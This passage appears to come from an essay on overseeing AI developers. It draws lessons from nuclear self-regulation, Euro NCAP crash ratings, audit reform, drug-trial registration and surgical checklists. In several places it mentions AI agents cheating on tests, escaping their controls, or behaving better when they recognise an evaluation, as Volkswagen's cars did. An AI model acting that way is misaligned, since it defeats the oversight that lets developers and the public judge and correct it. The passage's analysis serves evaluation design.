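King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs need impartial evaluation and use pressure from governments or outside groups to discipline members. Nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking differed in how closely companies' fortunes were linked and how many companies took part.

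| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Stockbroking | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Yes, through public opinion and shared liability | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Partly, when scandals scare off investors | Partly, but rivals may gain customers |
| An outsider can punish members | The NRC can close plants | Members faced ordinary regulation, but nobody enforced the codes | FINRA can expel members, under SEC supervision | Governments have some powers, but none backs a common alignment test |
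| Members are few and known | 26 operators in 2011 | About 160 among some 1,500 companies | Thousands, but registration is compulsory | Few at the frontier, though new ones can appear |
| Members accept a measure of performance | INPO's grades | No required level of emissions | Financial records and written rules | None for alignment |

The chemical companies had a strong shared fate, so shared fate alone can't be sufficient. It gave them a reason to act together, but they could protect themselves merely by improving the industry's image. Nuclear operators had the same temptation, but outside inspectors could expose a bad plant to its peers, its insurer and the NRC.

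AI developers also have less of a shared fate than nuclear operators. The nonprofits that sued in November named five companies, which suggests that an incident at one can create trouble for the others. But California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the export-control order in June froze only Anthropic's models. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition among nuclear operators, but a customer who loses faith in one AI company can quickly switch to a rival.

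The yearly value to a developer of making a careless rival safer is roughly

(p₀ − p₁) · (H − W)

where p₀ and p₁ are the rival's annual chances of an accident before and after the improvement, H is the harm the accident would do to the developer, and W is the business the developer would win from the rival. Suppose a shared standard cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, and the accident would cost the developer $1 billion through new restrictions and lost trust. If no customers switch, the standard is worth $20 million a year to the developer. If the developer would also win $800 million of the rival's business, the standard is worth only $4 million. When W exceeds H, the developer profits from the accident.

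A government could give frontier developers a financial reason to support inspections of one another by making them all contribute to the damages from a major accident, as reactor owners do. But a careful company would object to paying for a careless one unless it could help set the rules, and a careless company might take more risks if others shared its losses.

Governments already have some power to punish developers, including the EU's fines, but they have not tied it to the findings of an industry body. The three companies planning a body modelled on FINRA intended to proceed without federal oversight. The nuclear arrangement suggests that an industry body could keep most results confidential but report to the government any developer that refused to fix a serious problem. This would be a fairly simple improvement, provided the government had the authority and staff to act.

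The leading AI developers are few enough to meet as a group, but a company doesn't need a license to train a frontier model, as it does to run a reactor. Chinese companies and newcomers could therefore decline to join a self-regulatory body. FINRA's experience suggests that such a body can oversee many companies if the law requires them to join, though American law has less power over a foreign company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

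AI developers would find it harder than INPO did to send experts from one company to inspect another. Nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, while an AI company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. According to the Oil Spill Commission, Michael Bromwich, who then regulated offshore drilling, had a similar worry about oil companies inspecting one another's technology. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem, and developers could still compare grades without seeing how their rivals trained their models.

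INPO's history also supports starting with an imperfect measure. It set up its own inspection process a few years after its founding, once it had studied what to inspect and how. Its grades still rely partly on expert judgment. An AI body could similarly start by running one cheating test on every member's models and add others as evaluators learned which results predicted real incidents.

Outsiders would also need data to judge whether such a program worked. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent record of how often each company's agents cheat or escape their controls. Governments could start keeping one before the industry launches its program, so that researchers would have a baseline.

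## Tests imposed from outside: cars, company accounts and medicine

In 1997, a new organization began crashing popular cars and publishing star ratings for their safety. European police and hospitals were already recording crash injuries, so researchers could check whether cars with more stars protected people better. Car makers had not asked for the tests, and many attacked them.

### Crash-test ratings

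Before Euro NCAP began in November 1996, European law required only one full-scale crash test, which measured how far the steering column moved toward the driver in a frontal crash. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a history by people involved in the ratings, explains that government researchers had developed more realistic tests. Sweden's road administration and international motoring and consumer groups joined Britain's transport department in Euro NCAP to use these tests.

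The testers bought the cars themselves, so manufacturers couldn't supply specially prepared ones. In February 1997, they published results for seven small cars. Out of a possible four stars, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, the Rover 100 got one and the rest got two. The Independent's *Nice car* quotes the British industry's spokesman complaining that the tests "have been designed on purpose so that cars fail them". Rover objected that the tests were more severe than the law required. The testers replied that they had to consider speeds at which people were likely to die.

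Manufacturers also claimed that no car could ever earn four stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Five months later, the Volvo S40 earned four, which showed that the standard was achievable. Euro NCAP tested twelve other family cars with it, and the more expensive BMW 3 Series and Mercedes C-Class got only two stars. The S40's score doesn't show that the ratings had improved car design, because Volvo was already selling the car before the first results came out.

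The Independent's *The high road to disaster* (1997) reports that the industry still called the tests "trivial and misleading". By then, sales of the Rover 100 for January to May were 32% lower than a year earlier, and Rover withdrew the car within months. The car was an old design and its sales may have been falling anyway, but the one-star rating probably reduced them further. Manufacturers later started paying for tests of their own cars, and some, such as Renault, advertised their star ratings.

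By 2007, so many cars had five stars, the new maximum, that the ratings no longer distinguished well between them. Euro NCAP overhauled the system in 2009 and now updates its criteria every three years. The maximum is still five stars, so a new five-star car has passed harder tests than an old one. Each rating therefore carries a year and expires after six years. Euro NCAP's *How to read the stars* warns that comparing ratings from different years is meaningful only if the criteria changed little between those years.

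This makes it harder for some buyers to compare cars. Auto Express compared a new Dacia Jogger, which had one star, with a 2015 Kia Sorento, whose five stars had expired, and couldn't tell from the ratings which was safer. Still, having no comparison is better than having a misleading one. AI evaluators could easily put a version and an expiry date on every cheating rate, though the six years used for cars would be far too long.

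### Do more stars mean fewer injuries?

A simple count of injuries could mislead, because cautious people may buy safer cars. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* reduced this problem by studying pairs of cars that had hit each other. The usual calculation for such pairs is

R = (b + r) / (b + o)

where b is the number of crashes that injured both drivers, r the number that injured only the driver of the rated car, and o the number that injured only the other driver. If those numbers were 20, 50 and 80, R would be 0.7, meaning that the rated car's driver had a 30% lower risk.

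*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* found that, in real-world data, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than two-star or unrated cars, judged by severe and fatal injuries. It found no significant difference for minor injuries, and the relationship may not hold for every model. A later comparison, *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005), estimated that severe or fatal injuries fell by 12% with each additional star.

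In the largest of these studies, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues used data from 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden. They found that the risk of death was 40% lower (give or take 16 points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Some of that difference may come from five-star cars being newer.

It is harder to say how much the ratings themselves improved cars, because manufacturers would have had to make some of the same changes without them to pass new legal crash tests. Those tests took effect in October 1998 despite strong opposition from the industry, as Ward recalls in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*.

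Manufacturers also designed for the test. The dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, so manufacturers removed hazards there and often left hard structures nearby. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole area and deducting points for hazards anywhere a knee could reach. Evaluators of coding agents can likewise vary their scenarios to keep developers from designing for the test.

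Star ratings did much less to protect pedestrians. The European Commission described the industry's response as very poor, with fewer than 7% of cars earning three stars, and expected improvement only once a law came into force. Car buyers pay more readily to protect themselves than to protect strangers, and the same may be true of AI customers.

An AI model may behave better if it recognizes a test, which a car in a crash test cannot do. Emissions tests are a closer comparison. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect official tests and run more cleanly during them. Engineers at West Virginia University had helped to expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Evaluators could similarly look for cheating in records of AI agents' real work, but they would need permission to read those records.

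Euro NCAP also had an agreed harm to predict, since almost everyone agrees that a death is worse than a bruise. AI evaluators have no agreed scale of harm and no records against which to check a cheating rate.

### Common rules for company accounts

Suppose a company earns $12 million before it accounts for a $10 million payment. Its profit is $2 million if it counts the whole payment as this year's cost, but $11 million if it treats the payment as an investment and spreads it over ten years. Accounting rules determine which payments a company may spread. Before the 1929 stock market crash, American companies were largely free to make such choices and to decide how much to publish.

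Congress responded to the 1929 stock market crash with laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies selling shares to the public to publish accounts checked by outside accountants. It also gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over accounting methods. In 1938, the SEC decided to rely mostly on rules written by the accounting profession. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written most of those rules since 1973, and the SEC can overrule it.

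Companies continued to fight rules that made them look less profitable. In 1993, the board proposed that companies count stock options given to employees as a cost. After heavy lobbying, the Senate voted 88–9 for a resolution against the proposal, and the board settled for requiring disclosure. It did not require companies to count the cost until 2004, after a wave of accounting scandals. An AI standards body could face the same pressure over a rule that raised every developer's reported cheating rate.

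Economists disagree about how much the original laws helped. George Benston (1973) found no measurable benefit from the 1934 law, partly because many companies had already published the required figures. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) studied a 1964 law that extended the rules to companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Between the law's proposal and its start, the companies most affected gained 11.5% to 22.1% in value relative to similar companies already under the rules. This suggests that investors valued the disclosure, though it doesn't show that the accounts became more accurate.

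### When the audited company pays

Shared accounting rules did not ensure honest auditing. Companies paid their own auditors, so an auditor that objected to a company's accounts risked losing a client. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

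The large accounting firms had checked one another's work through peer review. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by its rival Deloitte. In 2000, the SEC had tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, but the firms and their allies in Congress forced it to accept a weaker rule.

That resistance collapsed in June 2002, when the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had treated $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. A month later, the Senate voted 99–0 for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. The SEC supervises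 the board, and a levy on listed companies and brokers funds it.

Some countries had refused to let the board's inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) measured the effect of these inspections by comparing foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls.

In 2023, the inspectors still concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Some auditors have also cheated. KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and its staff revised the paperwork for some of them in advance. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

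Companies still pay their own auditors, and a field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing this can help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the change in payment may not explain the whole effect.

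Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the American accounting board. The new body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. But financial auditors have advantages that AI evaluators lack. They can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds, and a company that invents its profits may eventually run out of money.

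### Registering drug trials in advance

Drug trials usually measure many outcomes. Researchers who choose which ones to emphasize after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. If the drug does nothing and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance of at least one such result among k independent outcomes is

1 − 0.975ᵏ

That comes to 22% for ten outcomes and 40% for 20. Registration exposes this kind of selection because researchers must publicly name their main outcome before the trial begins.

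A 1997 American law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Some drug companies objected to publishing details that could help competitors. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed studies that cast doubt on whether its antidepressant Paxil was safe and effective for children. That September, the editors of leading medical journals said they would not publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients.

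The journals had considerable power because drug companies and academics wanted to publish in them. Between May and October 2005, as the rule took effect, the number of trials in the registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714. In 2007, Congress extended compulsory registration to most trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required many of them to post results, usually within a year of finishing, with fines of up to $10,000 a day.

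*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

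In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, they could have presented that measure as the main result, and the later success rate would then have looked much like the earlier one. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, although some of those secondary benefits may have been real.

The design can't show that registration caused the decline. Every registered trial was also recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, because a similar share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo before 2000 (60%) and after (64%).

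Large trials also often fail to find a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials and found a significant main result favoring the treatment in only 33 (28%). That share is well above 8%, but the trials covered different treatments.

Compliance has been much weaker for reporting results than for registering trials. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that researchers had posted results on time for 41% of 4,209 trials covered by the American requirement, and on time or late for 64%. The government had not yet fined anyone. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their original plans. They wrote to the journals about unexplained changes in 58 of them, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. All five journals had endorsed a standard that required researchers to explain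 such changes.

AI developers could register a cheating test before running it, including the prompt, the number of runs and the definition of cheating. A developer that tried four prompts and published only the best result would then have to explain the three missing results. But registration is easier to evade for a cheating test than for a drug trial, which is hard to conduct secretly because it needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee. A developer can run a cheating test overnight and register it after seeing the score. Registration would therefore work best if an outside evaluator ran the test or could inspect the developer's full logs.

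### The surgical checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams. The team stops before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves, raise concerns and count the instruments.

Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist or expressed interest. From July 2010, Ontario's provincial government required hospitals to publish how often they used it.

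*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the province, before and after each adopted the checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have had a modest benefit. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the margin of error excludes anything close to the halving in the first study.

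Ontario's hospitals reported 92% compliance with the surgical safety checklist in the first three months of public reporting and at least 98% afterward. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists in Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most described incomplete or inconsistent use, and several said that staff marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead.

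Only about 6% of the people invited to an interview took part, so complaints may be overrepresented. But Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, also thought 100% self-reported compliance was unlikely (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, 2014).

Weak use could explain much of the difference between the two studies. If the checklist reduces deaths by a fraction r when a team really uses it, and teams really use it in a share u of operations, then

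overall reduction = u · r

Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8.5%. If the checklist can cut deaths by 47%, as in the first study, real use in only 18% of operations would produce that result. If it can cut them by 20%, real use would have to be about 42%. The official compliance figure of 98% doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* presents both sides of the debate. David Urbach and Justin Dimick doubt that a short checklist could prevent half of deaths after surgery. They note that before-and-after studies are prone to bias, and that the only randomized trial at the time, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Staff in the original eight hospitals may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

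Haynes and Atul Gawande, who helped to develop the checklist, blame poor implementation in Ontario. They also object that the study included many minor outpatient operations, with little risk of death to reduce. That objection doesn't explain much, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients fell by a similar proportion, from 1.71% to 1.58%. Their argument about implementation has more support:

| Place | How hospitals introduced the checklist | Deaths after surgery |
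|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Public reporting of compliance, with no formal team training required | Down about 8.5%, not significant |
| South Carolina | Voluntary program with coaching and team training | Down 22% in hospitals that completed it, but no overall effect in the state |
| Scotland | Part of a carefully supported national safety program | Down by more than a third, with no similar change for nonsurgical patients |

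These results can't prove that training caused the improvement. Hospitals that completed South Carolina's program may have been improving anyway, and Scotland introduced other safety measures as well. But the results fit the interviews, in which staff complained that they had received little training and that nobody had asked for their views.

The difference between formal compliance and real use would matter for AI too. A developer could run a cheating test on every release and report 100% compliance, even if nobody read the transcripts and no result ever delayed a launch. A better sign would be a bad result that led the developer to retrain a model, add a safeguard or postpone a release. Counting such cases wouldn't be enough, because a developer that fixed problems early would have few of them. Evaluators with employee-level access could attend the meetings where managers discuss the results.

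Hospitals could also discover that their compliance figures were misleading, because Ontario's health records included deaths regardless of what anyone had ticked on the checklist. There is currently no such independent record for checking an AI developer's compliance figures.
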